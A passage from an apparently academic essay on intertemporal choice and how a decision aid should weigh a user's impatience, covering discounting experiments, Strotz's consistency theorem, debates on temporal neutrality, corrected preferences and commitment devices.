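If everyone followed Fisher's rule, their answers to questions about money would reveal their interest rates but not their patience. Read and colleagues imagine an ant and a grasshopper who each earn $1,000 a month and can save at 3 percent. The ant saves $900 and the grasshopper $100. Both would be indifferent between a dollar now and $1.03 in a year, because each has already saved as much as it wants to at that rate.

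People mostly demand far more than market interest for waiting. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018) made all payments by instant bank transfer, so participants could easily exploit differences between the experiment's rates and the market's. The results still contradicted the idea that people do so. This counts against Fisher's rule as a description of behaviour, but not as advice. If people ignore the rule because they have never thought of it, an aid that explains it could make them better off.

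Senecal, Wang and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in four experiments, reported in *Normative arguments from experts and peers reduce delay discounting*. In the first, 93 Americans recruited online made 51 choices between $10 to $34 now and $25 to $35 up to six months later. They then wrote a paragraph to persuade others to choose as they had. Only 47 percent mentioned interest, savings or other investments (62 percent of the more patient half and 33 percent of the less patient half). Some who mentioned investing got the numbers badly wrong. One would take $19 now instead of $23 in 55 days, to invest it, which makes sense only at an annual return of about 140 percent.

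The second experiment tested whether an explanation would change choices. Eighty people from the University of Pennsylvania community, most of them students, made 102 choices before and after the intervention, and the researchers paid each person according to one choice picked at random. Half read a neutral "financial guide" to Fisher's reasoning. It gave the example of a choice between $20 now and $30 in a month. A reader who wanted to spend $20 today could charge it to a credit card at 20 percent a year, wait for the $30, pay off the card and have about $9.70 left. The guide also described a case where taking the money now was better, and warned that people without credit might reasonably choose differently. Separately, half the participants saw the annual interest rates implied by their earlier choices.

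The third experiment used a much more forceful guide with 20 new participants. Every reader saw the sentence "You are more impatient than most participants", which could not have been true of them all. The guide also said that any expert would recommend nearly always taking the larger amount. In the fourth experiment, 64 people each read one paragraph by a fellow participant. Two of the four paragraphs argued for patience and two for impatience. In each pair, one relied mainly on financial reasoning and the other described what the reader might do with the money.

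The table shows each average discount rate as the delay at which a payment loses half its value. At an interest rate of 20 percent a year, a payment would take almost four years to lose half its value.

| What participants read | People | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral guide | 40 | 75 days | 114 days | 96 days |
| No guide | 40 | 94 days | 98 days | Under 98 days |
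| Forceful guide | 20 | 87 days | 578 days | 231 days |
| Peer's case for patience | 32 | 62 days | 124 days | Not tested |
| Peer's case for impatience | 32 | 55 days | 45 days | Not tested |

The neutral guide lowered discount rates by 35 percent, and they were still 23 percent lower a month later. Seeing the implied interest rates had no significant effect. The forceful guide lowered discount rates by 85 percent, to about 48 percent a year by the researchers' calculation, but much of the reduction faded within the month. Some readers may have been trying to please the experimenter, and there was no comparison group. Even so, only two of the 20 readers chose the later payment every time. Paragraphs in which peers argued for patience halved discount rates, while those arguing for impatience raised them by 21 percent, just short of statistical significance.

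Not knowing Fisher's argument therefore seems to explain some of people's measured impatience, but far from all of it. The fourth experiment also leaves some doubt about how much the argument itself contributed, because the patient paragraph about dinners and savings goals worked about as well as the financial one. However, the paragraph about dinners and savings goals also compared waiting to putting money in the bank.

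Senecal and colleagues consider several reasons why rates stayed so high. Risk probably explains little of this, since only 16 percent of the first group mentioned it. Credit limits could explain a rate near 50 percent, but not the rates of several hundred percent that remained after the neutral guide. Borrowing $20 and remembering to repay it may also be too much trouble for a gain of a few dollars. They suggest testing this with larger sums.

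A decision aid should also account for that trouble. At 4 percent, waiting for $105 instead of taking $100 gains the user 96 cents in today's money, and she could reasonably decide that arranging a loan for that isn't worthwhile. If the choice were between $10,000 and $10,500, the gain would be $96.

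## The case for a rational standard of patience

A patient can't use an interest rate to work out how much a healthy year at 70 is worth compared with one at 40. If the designer doesn't want to copy the user's patience in such cases, the obvious alternative is to base the aid's weights on a theory of rational choice. Economists usually require consistency, which lets a person discount at any rate as long as she applies the same rate to every period. Many philosophers require temporal neutrality, which rules out valuing a benefit less just because it comes later. The second user in the opening example, who multiplies a benefit's value by 0.6975 for every year of delay, meets the economists' requirement but is very far from meeting the philosophers'.

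### Strotz's theorem

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan for her future will still want to follow it later. He assumed that nothing surprises her in the meantime. In his model she has a fixed stock of something to consume over several years. The best plan gives every year the same discounted marginal utility, because otherwise she could gain by moving some consumption to a year where an extra unit counts for more:

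D(t) × marginal utility in year t = the same amount for every t

A year later, every remaining date is a year closer and gets a new weight. Her old plan is still the best one only if the new weights stand in the same ratios as the old ones. In Strotz's example, the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. That holds for every pair of neighbouring years only if each year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion:

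D(t + 1)/D(t) = δ for every t, and therefore D(t) = δᵗ

Among discount functions that depend only on delay, only the exponential one guarantees that a person will want to keep to her plans. A preference for a particular date doesn't change this result. Strotz might want champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in August as it was in January.

### How a reversal can cost her

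Callender illustrates the difference with a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week. One person halves the value of a reward for every week of delay, while another halves it only for the first week. The table shows what each payment is worth today to each person.

| | $100 now | $110 in one week | $100 in one week | $110 in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the value every week | $100 | $55 | $50 | $27.50 |
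| Halves the value once | $100 | $55 | $50 | $55 |

The person who halves the value every week always takes the $100. The person who halves it once takes the $100 if she can have it now, but prefers the $110 when both payments are delayed by another week. If she discounts the same way next week, she will switch to the $100 when she can have it immediately.

Critics argue that other people could exploit such reversals. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, describes a woman called Alice who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, a Thursday unit is worth 0.8 of a Wednesday unit to her. On Tuesday, with Wednesday only a day away, it is worth 0.2.

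- On Monday, someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. The 30 are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts and now expects 40 and 90.
- On Tuesday, someone offers her 10 more units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. The 40 are now worth only 8 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts again and ends up with 50 and 50.

Alice has lost 10 units on each day through two trades that both looked good to her. Knowing about the second offer in advance wouldn't help. If she refused Monday's trade, she would still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 and 20, which on Monday she likes less than 50 and 50. A steady discounter would never lose on both days. With a constant weight of 0.8 she would refuse Tuesday's trade, and with 0.2 she would refuse Monday's.

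Callender doubts that this makes Alice irrational. An exploiter would have to know when she will change her mind and at what prices, and she may reasonably expect never to meet one. That is a fair reply to the story about trades, but a person can also lose from reversals that nobody exploits. The equipment buyer in the earlier example lost her whole gain by postponing the purchase every year. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with her later self, as long as she takes the conflict into account, for instance by committing herself in advance.

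### Any steady rate is consistent

Strotz's theorem restricts the shape of the discount function but not the discount rate. Someone who halves the value of a benefit for each week of delay would take one unit now over four quadrillion units in a year. She would never reverse that choice, but she might still regret it. Callender imagines a steep exponential discounter who spends a fortune in one weekend and wakes on Monday to unpaid bills. The theorem doesn't cover such regret because it is only about how her plans for the future compare.

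The first user, with her β of 0.75 and δ of 0.93, reverses her plans, but the theorem doesn't determine how to advise her. An aid could make her consistent by applying 0.93 to every year and advising her to wait for the 130 units. It could equally apply 0.6975 to every year and advise her to take the 100. Strotz asked whether people ought to learn to use a constant rate, and if so, why it should match their impatience at the present moment. He suggested trusting a person's judgement about how to divide things between future dates when none of them is close. That would favour 0.93, but it rests on a view about when people judge well, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

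A tool should also be careful about accusing her of inconsistency. When she filled in two choice lists, one with a front-end delay, she expressed preferences about two different pairs of payments. She didn't reverse either of them. Following the economist Yoram Halevy, Callender separates three conditions:

- **Stationarity:** moving both outcomes later by the same amount doesn't change how she ranks them today.
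- **Time consistency:** she ranks two dated outcomes in the same way as the dates approach.
- **Time invariance:** on any other day, she would rank the same outcomes at the same delays in the same way.

Any two of these imply the third. Violating stationarity therefore leads the user to reverse her choice only if she keeps discounting as she does now, and many people don't. Wendy Janssens and colleagues questioned people in rural Nigeria twice and found that 43.4 percent violated time consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. The people who changed their minds without violating stationarity tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income, which is a good reason to change a plan. So an aid that has only the two lists can warn the user that she will change her mind if she discounts the same way next year, but it can't predict that she will change it.

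### Why the date might not matter

Temporal neutrality does imply a discount rate, which is zero. Jevons's person of perfect good sense meets this standard, since he allows for uncertainty but not for remoteness. Callender recounts that other economists of the period mostly agreed. Arthur Pigou blamed discounting on a "faulty telescopic faculty", which makes distant pleasures look smaller than they are. Frank Ramsey, in a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination.

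Pigou and Ramsey explained how people come to discount the future, but discounting is an error only if people have no good reason for it. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that they have none. He held that what he will feel in a year "should be just as important to me as my feelings next minute", provided that he can predict both equally well. In his view, a rational person cares impartially about every part of her conscious life, much as a judge should care impartially about every person.

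The philosopher Preston Greene gives a more recent defence in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. A researcher offers a participant one cookie now or two tomorrow. Nobody objects if the participant takes the one because the researcher could be lying or tomorrow's cookies could be stale. But if her main reason is to get a cookie sooner, Greene argues, she is choosing a life that she herself expects to contain less pleasure, and doing so for an arbitrary reason. He suggests that people's sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rough guide to probability, which would explain why "sooner" still feels like a reason after she has allowed for the risk.

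Some philosophers reply that a preference can be arbitrary without being irrational. Someone offered opera tickets for this month or next, all else equal, can pick this month for no reason. She loses nothing by doing so, while the first user gives up 30 units to have her benefit a year sooner. A permissivist, Greene's term for someone who thinks reason allows discounting of any shape, would accept even that loss, because the user gets less in total only because she wants it sooner, and what she wants is up to her. Greene thinks the whole dispute depends on whether anyone can criticise the content of a preference, or only how well a person's preferences fit together.

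Many people are already neutral about when good and bad things happen. In *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, Miller, Norton and Latham describe a survey they ran with Greene and another colleague. It asked people when they would like to eat their favourite and most disliked meals. On average, people wanted the good meal soon and the bad one later, but a large group had no preference, and another large group wanted the good meal later or the bad one sooner. People in the last group may enjoy looking forward to good things and hate waiting for unpleasant ones, and a neutralist would allow preferences based on those feelings.

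### Caring less about a distant self

Derek Parfit offered a reason for discounting the future that goes beyond the delay itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that a person has special reason to care about her future partly because of her psychological connectedness with it, meaning the memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits that carry over from one time to another. Fewer of these carry over to her self in 40 years than to her self next week, so she can rationally care less about the more distant self.

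Ahmed works out what discount function this reason would support. If each connection has a fixed chance of breaking each day, and that chance differs between kinds of connection, then each kind fades exponentially at its own rate. In his deliberately extreme example, half of Alice's connections are memories, of which 50 percent disappear each day, and the other half are character traits, of which 20 percent disappear each day.

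Connectedness after T days = 0.5 × 0.5ᵀ + 0.5 × 0.8ᵀ

This comes to 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. Her concern falls by 32 percent over the second day but 28 percent over the third. The decline slows because the memories fade first, so the longer-lasting traits make up a growing share of what remains. Alice discounted in this steep-then-flat way when two trades left her 10 units worse off on each day. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument justifies only an exploitable form of discounting.

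Parfit also counted psychological continuity, which links two selves through a chain of overlapping strong connections even when few direct ones remain. Continuity either holds or doesn't, so if Alice gives it a fixed share of the weight, this works like adding a connection that never fades, and the decline in weight still slows over time. She could instead weight each date by the probability that she will still be continuous with the person who enjoys the benefit. That can produce a constant discount rate, but then she is discounting for the risk of not surviving, which is no argument against neutrality.

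Alice could also escape exploitation by growing more patient over the years, at exactly the rate that keeps her old plans attractive. Ahmed replies that Parfit's reason doesn't support growing more patient. Her ties to the self nine days ahead of her may be exactly as strong next year as they are now, so they give her no reason to care more about that self next year.

The argument defeats Parfit's only if exploitability is a sign of irrationality, and Callender's doubts about that apply here too. The size of the discount is a simpler problem for a designer. Suppose, more realistically, that half of a user's connections to her present self fade at 20 percent a year and half at 1 percent. Her weight on next year would be about 0.9, so she should wait for the 130 units. The first user's weight of 0.70 would be justified only if 30 percent of those connections faded within a year. That might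 happen to someone with dementia, but it doesn't plausibly explain ordinary impatience.

### Can uneven discounting be rational?

Callender thinks that discounting at uneven rates is often perfectly sensible, and his main example is people who face serious hazards. Suppose that a user is waiting for a benefit from a source that is either solid, with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, or shaky, with a 50 percent chance, and that she thinks the two equally likely. The chance that she gets the benefit is 74.5 percent if it is due in one year and 61.5 percent if it is due in two, so the first year of waiting reduces the benefit's expected value by about 25 percent and the second by only about 17 percent.

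She discounts steeply at first and then less steeply, yet she won't reverse her plans. If the source survives the first year, it is more likely to be the solid kind, so she will then discount another year of waiting by 17 percent, as she planned. Ahmed makes this point about a model by Peter Sozou, in which a person doesn't know her own risk of dying and becomes more patient the longer she lives.

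A neutralist can accept all of this, because the user is discounting for risk. Callender claims, more boldly, that nobody can separate a pure time preference from such reasons. Anyone who chooses between this year and next is also choosing between two ages, and she knows that she will die. Separating time from ageing might require a world with different physical laws, and Callender sees no reason for her to follow the standards of such a world. Miller and colleagues add that deliberation depends on memories and other records of the past. They argue that such records can exist only where physical processes also make things age, so a being with pure time preferences would not be a decision-maker.

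Greene replies that neutralists don't need to find a pure case, in which someone prefers an option only because it is sooner. Someone might pick a fish and chip shop both because it is cheap and because it offers a higher chance of food poisoning. The chance of food poisoning is a bad reason, even though she also has a good one, and even if nobody has ever chosen a shop for the food poisoning alone. "It's sooner" could likewise be a bad reason that always comes mixed with good ones.

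People can also give a good reason too much weight. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, gives the example of someone who wants a free doughnut today because waiting a week would be unpleasant, but who overestimates how unpleasant it would be. Her preference is arbitrary even though it isn't purely about time. Smartt adds that a standard still applies when it is hard to tell who is breaking it. There can be a fact about what someone's preference is based on even if nobody can discover it.

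*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a longer version of a paper Callender published in 2023, contains a reply to Greene. Suppose someone doesn't want to go to a baseball game downtown because it is too far. The traffic puts him off, and he would happily go if he could walk or be beamed there. Distance affects his choice only through the journey, so it is hard to say whether he has any bias towards nearby places as such.

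Most of this exchange concerns what an observer can conclude about a person. To call a user's impatience irrational, a decision aid would need to identify its basis, and Callender is probably right that it usually can't. But it can give temporally neutral advice without diagnosing her. It can collect information about her health, the risks and her plans, weigh each appropriately, and give no further weight to the date. If she has a good reason for wanting something now but doesn't mention it or can't put it into words, the aid may wrongly advise her to wait.

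### Exponential discounting from neutral premises

Callender has also tried to build the best possible argument for the exponential standard, without committing himself to it. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, divides neutrality into two requirements:

- **Tensed neutrality:** it shouldn't matter to her preferences where the present falls. Her ranking of a benefit in 2030 and another in 2031 should stay the same as those years approach, which is time consistency.
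- **Tenseless neutrality:** calendar dates shouldn't matter in themselves. She should rank a benefit now and another in a year in the same way whether she chooses in 2026 or 2027, which is time invariance.

Together these imply stationarity. Stationarity implies exponential discounting, given some standard assumptions about utility.

The derivation is valid, but it uses a weaker form of neutrality than most neutralists believe in. Someone who halves a benefit's value for each week of delay meets both requirements, because both allow her to prefer earlier benefits to later ones. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Callender counts among the neutralists, expressly denied that we have reason to care more or less about something because it comes earlier or later. Greene objected to the 2021 version of the argument on similar grounds, comparing it to defending a flat tax by quoting an anarchist who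 thinks all taxation is theft.

Callender needs a stricter condition to get from a constant rate to a rate of zero. In the longer version's example, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one must still prefer it whenever the two cars arrive, even if the blue one comes at once and the red one in a hundred years. Callender also suggests there that anyone who defends this condition must give up the view, which economists share with David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own.

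The weaker requirements have problems too. People's tastes change, and Callender remarks that someone who bought a bright orange car because she had wanted one ten years ago would seem more strange than rational. Calendar dates can also matter, because of anniversaries, wars and financial crashes. Callender likes the philosopher Katie Steele's answer to this second problem, which is to count such things as part of the outcome, so that champagne on a birthday is a different good from champagne the day after. The discount function then has to cover only distance from the present, and Steele argues that this narrower discounting should be exponential.

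This is a sensible way to build an aid, since it separates a user's reasons for wanting something on a certain date from her impatience. But it doesn't settle what the discount rate should be, and it doesn't help a user whose tastes are going to change. Greene doubts that reason requires a constant rate. If two people may rationally discount at different rates, he asks, why must one person keep the same rate all her life? He concludes that the serious options are neutrality and permissivism. That seems right about rationality, although a user might still have practical reasons to be consistent, since abandoned plans waste time and effort.

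### What a tool could tell the user

Suppose the first user asks whether to take 100 units now or 130 next year. An aid that relied on consistency could point out that she would plan to wait if both options were a year further off, but would change her mind when the time came if she still discounted as she does today. It could ask which choice she would rather stand by. It could not tell her to wait, and it would have no grounds to criticise the second user, who consistently prefers the 100.

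A neutral aid could advise both users to wait, because they would get 30 more units and the earlier date is no reason to accept less. By the same reasoning it would have to recommend 101 units next year over 100 now, which many users would find hard to accept.

Neither aid should describe its advice simply as the rational choice. Greene thinks that any discounting for time itself is irrational, most economists since Strotz have allowed it at a steady rate, and Callender allows much more. A user who hears only that waiting is rational will probably assume that the question is settled. Senecal and colleagues' test of a forceful guide suggests that appeals to authority may also be powerful. But when the choice is about benefit rather than money, it would be false to say that every expert would recommend waiting.

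The aid should therefore tell her, in a few sentences, when its advice depends on a contested standard. It could explain that waiting brings her 30 percent more, that it has counted next year as much as this one, and that philosophers disagree about whether she must do the same. It could add that taking the 100 units is better for her if next year matters to her less than about 77 percent as much as this year. If the later offer were 150 units, even her own weights would favour waiting, and the aid could leave out the philosophical disagreement.

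## The case for correcting users by their own considered aims

An aid could also tell the first user to wait without appealing to a standard she might reject. She may already think taking the 100 units would be a mistake, much as people who mean to save for retirement often think they should have signed up years ago. On this middle view, the aid follows her corrected preferences, which are what she would choose without the errors that the designer can identify. Her own aims determine what counts as an error. The designer then has to tell errors from preferences, which is often impossible from the user's behaviour alone.

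### Revealed preferences and actual interests

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish a person's revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what she does, from her normative preferences, which represent her actual interests. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a taste that others should respect. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may be confused, since surveyed workers, on average, rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Beshears and colleagues list five signs that revealed and normative preferences may differ.

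Many people stay with whatever default they are given. When new employees at four American companies had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25 and 43 percent had joined after six months. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86 and 96 percent were in the plan after the same period. A tool that estimated patience from these records would rate staff hired after the change as far more patient than staff hired before it, although only the default had changed.

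Complexity can also keep people's choices from reflecting their considered aims. Every ten extra funds on a retirement plan's menu was associated with a drop of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in participation. Distant consequences are also hard to forecast. Someone may save little because she discounts the future steeply, or because she discounts it mildly but underestimates her medical bills in old age. Her savings rate would look the same in either case.

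People also make worse choices when they have had little chance to learn. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time they pay a fee, their chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. A middle-aged worker gets no such feedback on whether she is saving enough. Marketing is another sign that a choice may be a mistake. Fees differ about tenfold among funds that track the same index of 500 American shares, partly because some funds have stronger brands.

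The last sign of a possible mistake is intertemporal choice. People's preferences between dates can reverse, and even a steady discount rate may not represent their interests. American households' savings imply a rate of around 5 percent a year, much higher than a 40-year-old's risk of dying within the year, which was about 0.2 percent in 1996. But every choice over time has this sign, so it can't help an aid pick out the mistaken ones, and the aid has to rely mostly on the other four.

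### Estimating what the user wants

Beshears and colleagues describe six ways of estimating normative preferences and regard none of them as ideal.

| Method | What the designer relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | A fitted model of behaviour, plus assumptions about which parts of it are errors | Both the model and the assumptions may be wrong |
| Active decisions | What people choose when they have no default to fall back on | It removes only the errors that defaults cause |
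| Asymptotic choice | What people choose after long experience | People make some choices only once |
| Aggregated choices | The average of many people's choices, in the hope that their errors cancel out | It hides differences between people, and shared errors don't cancel out |
| Self-reports | What people say they want or intend | Talk is cheap, and people may want to look good |
| Informed preferences | Expert advice and the choices of well-trained people | Short courses rarely change behaviour, and some are really marketing |

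In *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Laibson (2010) gives participation rates for retirement savings plans at a typical American firm after one year. About 40 percent of employees join when they have to sign up, 50 percent when the form is very simple, 70 percent when they have to choose whether to join, and 90 percent when the firm enrols them automatically. He asks which of these rates reflects the normative preference.

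Several of the methods suggest that the 40 percent figure is too low. More people join when they have to decide whether to, and they choose savings rates that employees under the ordinary system take about three years to reach. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

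These results describe groups, but a decision aid advises one person. About 30 percent of employees stay out of the plan even when they have to choose, and some of them surely have good reasons. To find out whether its user has such reasons, the aid can ask how much she wants to save and have her choose a rate without suggesting a figure. If she says she wants to save more and has just never filled in the form, the aid has good grounds for telling her to fill it in, but much weaker grounds for telling her whether to save 8 percent or 12.

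Beshears and colleagues compare a good public adviser to a doctor, whose patients are free to ignore the advice. They think a government should advise people only when different measures of their preferences mostly agree, and should otherwise leave them alone. A decision aid can't reasonably stay silent when a user asks which option to take, but it can tell her that her stated plans and her behaviour favour different options.

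### Setting β to 1

The usual correction for present bias is a simple form of structural estimation. The designer fits β and δ to the user's choices, then sets β to 1 and keeps the fitted δ. Economists call the result the long-run criterion. Laibson presents the claim that "β is a bias and δ is legitimate discounting" as an assumption that the economist adds after fitting the model. He also says that empirical evidence alone can't settle normative debates.

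With β set to 1, the aid advises the first user to wait for the 130 units and the second user, who has no present bias to remove, to take the 100. The two users therefore get opposite advice, even though they would make the same choice today. A defender can reply that only the first user would, at other times, disagree with the choice she makes today.

That disagreement is also lopsided. Suppose the first user is comparing benefits in 2035 and 2036. At any date before 2035 she discounts the later benefit by 7 percent, but in 2035 she wants to discount it by 30 percent. All her earlier selves agree, and only the 2035 self, who would get the earlier benefit, disagrees. This is a good reason to give the plan some authority, provided that the fitted β measures present bias, though some of the evidence for present bias may exaggerate it.

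Laibson lists several other standards, including equal weight on every period and discounting only for the risk of death, and remarks that they are all nearly the same in practice. That is true of putting off a form for a week but not of a pension, because a δ of 0.93 a year gives a benefit 30 years away only 11 percent of its full weight. An aid that removes the user's present bias may still recommend far less saving than one that weights every period equally.

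### Why trust the self who plans?

The long-run criterion favors the plans people make in advance over the choices they make in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that someone could argue for either. People who plan ahead are removed from the temptation, so their self-control is less likely to lapse. But perhaps people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment, and their plans are "excessively intellectualized". In January, a student might plan to study every Saturday in July without foreseeing how much she will want a free afternoon by then. If she abandons the plan, she may be weak-willed, or she may have noticed something she left out. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone can't settle whether the plan or the later choice is right.

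Their own criterion respects choices only where they don't conflict. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she would never choose the second when the first was available, whenever and however she made the choice. Suppose the first user is considering 100 units in one year or a larger benefit in two years, and could choose either today or a year from now:

- If the later benefit is above about 143 units, she would wait whenever she chose, so waiting is better.
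- If it is below about 107.5 units, she would take the 100 whenever she chose, so taking it is better.
- Between those amounts she would plan to wait but then take the 100, so the criterion doesn't rank the options.

An aid using this criterion would have no advice about 130 units, even though the user needs advice there. If the 100 units are available now, she can make the choice only now, and taking them is the right choice under the criterion. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the criterion may settle choices only over short horizons when β applies to short periods such as days. An aid could use it to advise against a week's procrastination but could rarely use it to rank two retirement plans.

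They also allow the analyst to leave out choices that are poor guides to welfare, and say that refinements of this kind can justify the long-run criterion. A designer therefore has reason to make the aid set aside a choice if the user misread the offer or was distracted, but not merely because she chose differently earlier.

### Is there a consistent self underneath?

A more radical objection is that the user may have no considered preference for the aid to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that behavioural economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists treat limited attention and weak self-control as part of the shell, and try to work out what the agent inside would have chosen without them. But the economists don't explain what kind of reasoning gives this inner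 agent complete and consistent preferences.

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, people were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. Both groups were choosing a week ahead, so setting β = 1 to remove the extra weight on the present would not show whether the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the considered choice.

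Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but has perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he can follow his inclination towards whichever is at the front without making a mistake. Removing Joe's errors would then leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

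They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy supply. A user makes a similar mistake if she turns down $130 next year for $100 now when she could borrow the $100 cheaply. But choosing between a benefit this year and a larger one next year may be more like Joe's choice between cake and fruit.

One reply is that corrected preferences need not be the wishes of an inner rational agent. By Infante and colleagues' own account, the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, and removing mistakes makes that evidence better. Later, in *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were criticising.

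*The econ within or the econ above* offers another reply, which relies on the distinction between procedural rationality (reasoning well) and structural rationality (having attitudes that fit together). An adviser can look for a better fit among a user's attitudes without supposing that there is a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. For example, if a user wants to retire at 65 and believes she is saving too little to do so, raising her contributions would fit her other attitudes better than leaving them unchanged, as she has done.

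But she could also make her plans fit together by deciding to retire at 70. The second reply removes the need for an inner agent, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies a related choice between two ways of inferring normative preferences from behaviour. An economist can assume that a person's real preferences don't depend on context, or treat the consumer as sovereign. Treating the user as sovereign seems better in an aid for individuals. The aid can show her that her plans don't fit together and let her decide which one to change.

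### Joining a gym

Telling a user to act on her considered aim may be bad advice even when that aim is clear. Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Joining a gym costs 1 unit, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit one period later is 30. The user discounts hyperbolically, with D(t) = 1/(1 + t), and can go home at either of the first two steps for a value of 0.

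- Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1.
- Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

So she wants to join and exercise, but once she has joined, she would rather go home. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of planner who deal with this differently. A resolute planner sticks to the plan that was best at the start. A naive planner makes the best plan at each step without foreseeing that she will change it. A sophisticated planner foresees what she will do later and plans accordingly.

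| Planner | Joins? | Exercises? | Value by her weights at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Naive | Yes | No | −1 |
| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 |

All three would act alike with exponential discounting. Here the resolute planner does best by the weights all three start with, but an aid can't make someone resolute by telling her that her plan is good.

The β = 1 correction has the same problem. This user's discount function has no separate β, but a β of 0.75 and a δ of 2/3 give the same weights over these three dates. With β set to 1, the plan is worth about +1.67 at the start, and exercising is worth +4 once she has joined. An aid that used the corrected weights for everything would therefore advise her to join and predict that she will exercise. If she is naive, she would pay for the membership and then not exercise.

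The aid needs a prescriptive utility model to judge outcomes and a descriptive one to predict what the user will do. Laibson similarly recommends that people who design savings plans aim to satisfy employees' corrected preferences but assume that employees will behave as the fitted model predicts.

If the user has no way to commit herself to exercising and will probably go home instead, the aid should tell her not to join, even though it rates exercising as good for her. If it is unclear what she will do, the aid can compare the fee with the value of exercising times the chance that she will exercise. By her weights at the start, exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2, so the fee of 1 is worth paying only if that chance is above 50 percent. By the corrected weights, a chance above 37.5 percent is enough. Her own estimate may be too high, since a naive planner expects to carry out every plan, so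 the aid should also ask how often she used her last membership.

The advice changes if she can commit herself, for example by giving a friend a deposit that she loses if she skips the session. Once she has joined, exercising is worth 1 unit less to her than going home, so a deposit worth 2 units would be enough to make her go, and she would get it back. The aid should then advise her to join and leave the deposit. At the start she would be willing to pay a fee of up to 1 unit for this arrangement. A sophisticated user will understand why she needs the deposit, but a naive one will think it unnecessary, and the aid may have to show her how often she has skipped sessions before.

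Commitment also has drawbacks that the example leaves out. If she injures her knee, a strict arrangement would make her choose between losing the deposit and exercising on a bad knee, so the friend should agree to return the money if she is ill or hurt. A deposit also enforces the planner's view more strongly than advice does, since the self who wants to go home can ignore advice without losing any money. If Bernheim and Rangel's doubts about the planner are right in her case, the deposit may bind her to the wrong choice.

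### Letting the user choose the correction

A user can give the correction authority by asking for it. Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*, argue that people can often nudge themselves by arranging their own surroundings, and can even remove options they don't want to be tempted by. Reijula and Hertwig think self-nudging avoids the usual worries about paternalism and manipulation because people choose these measures for themselves. A decision aid could offer the first user a setting that removes her present bias from its advice. If she turned it on, the aid could later tell her to wait for the 130 units because she had asked for that kind of advice.

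The weakness of this solution is that she will probably choose the setting in advance, so her planning self decides how the aid treats her acting self. The designer could make this fairer by asking her again when she is about to take the 100. If she still wants the correction, both selves support it. If she rejects it, the aid could let her turn the setting off after a day's delay, which gives her acting self a say without letting a passing impulse undo the plan. The delay wouldn't resolve the conflict if the offer expired within the hour.

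The aid may also influence the aims it asks about. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly construct their preferences while answering questions about them, so asking is itself an intervention. A user who has just described her ideal retirement may give more patient answers than if she had just described a holiday she keeps postponing. If the aid always asked about retirement first, it could correct her behaviour to fit aims it had helped to create. Asking on different days and in different orders would at least show which of her answers are stable.

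### Owing a duty to the user's interests

Self-nudging can't help a user who doesn't know she is making a mistake. An adviser who owes a duty to her interests might still have the authority to correct her. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI systems. A fiduciary, such as a doctor, lawyer or trustee, has a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person who relies on them. The usual justification is that clients lack the expertise to check the work or specify in advance everything they want done.

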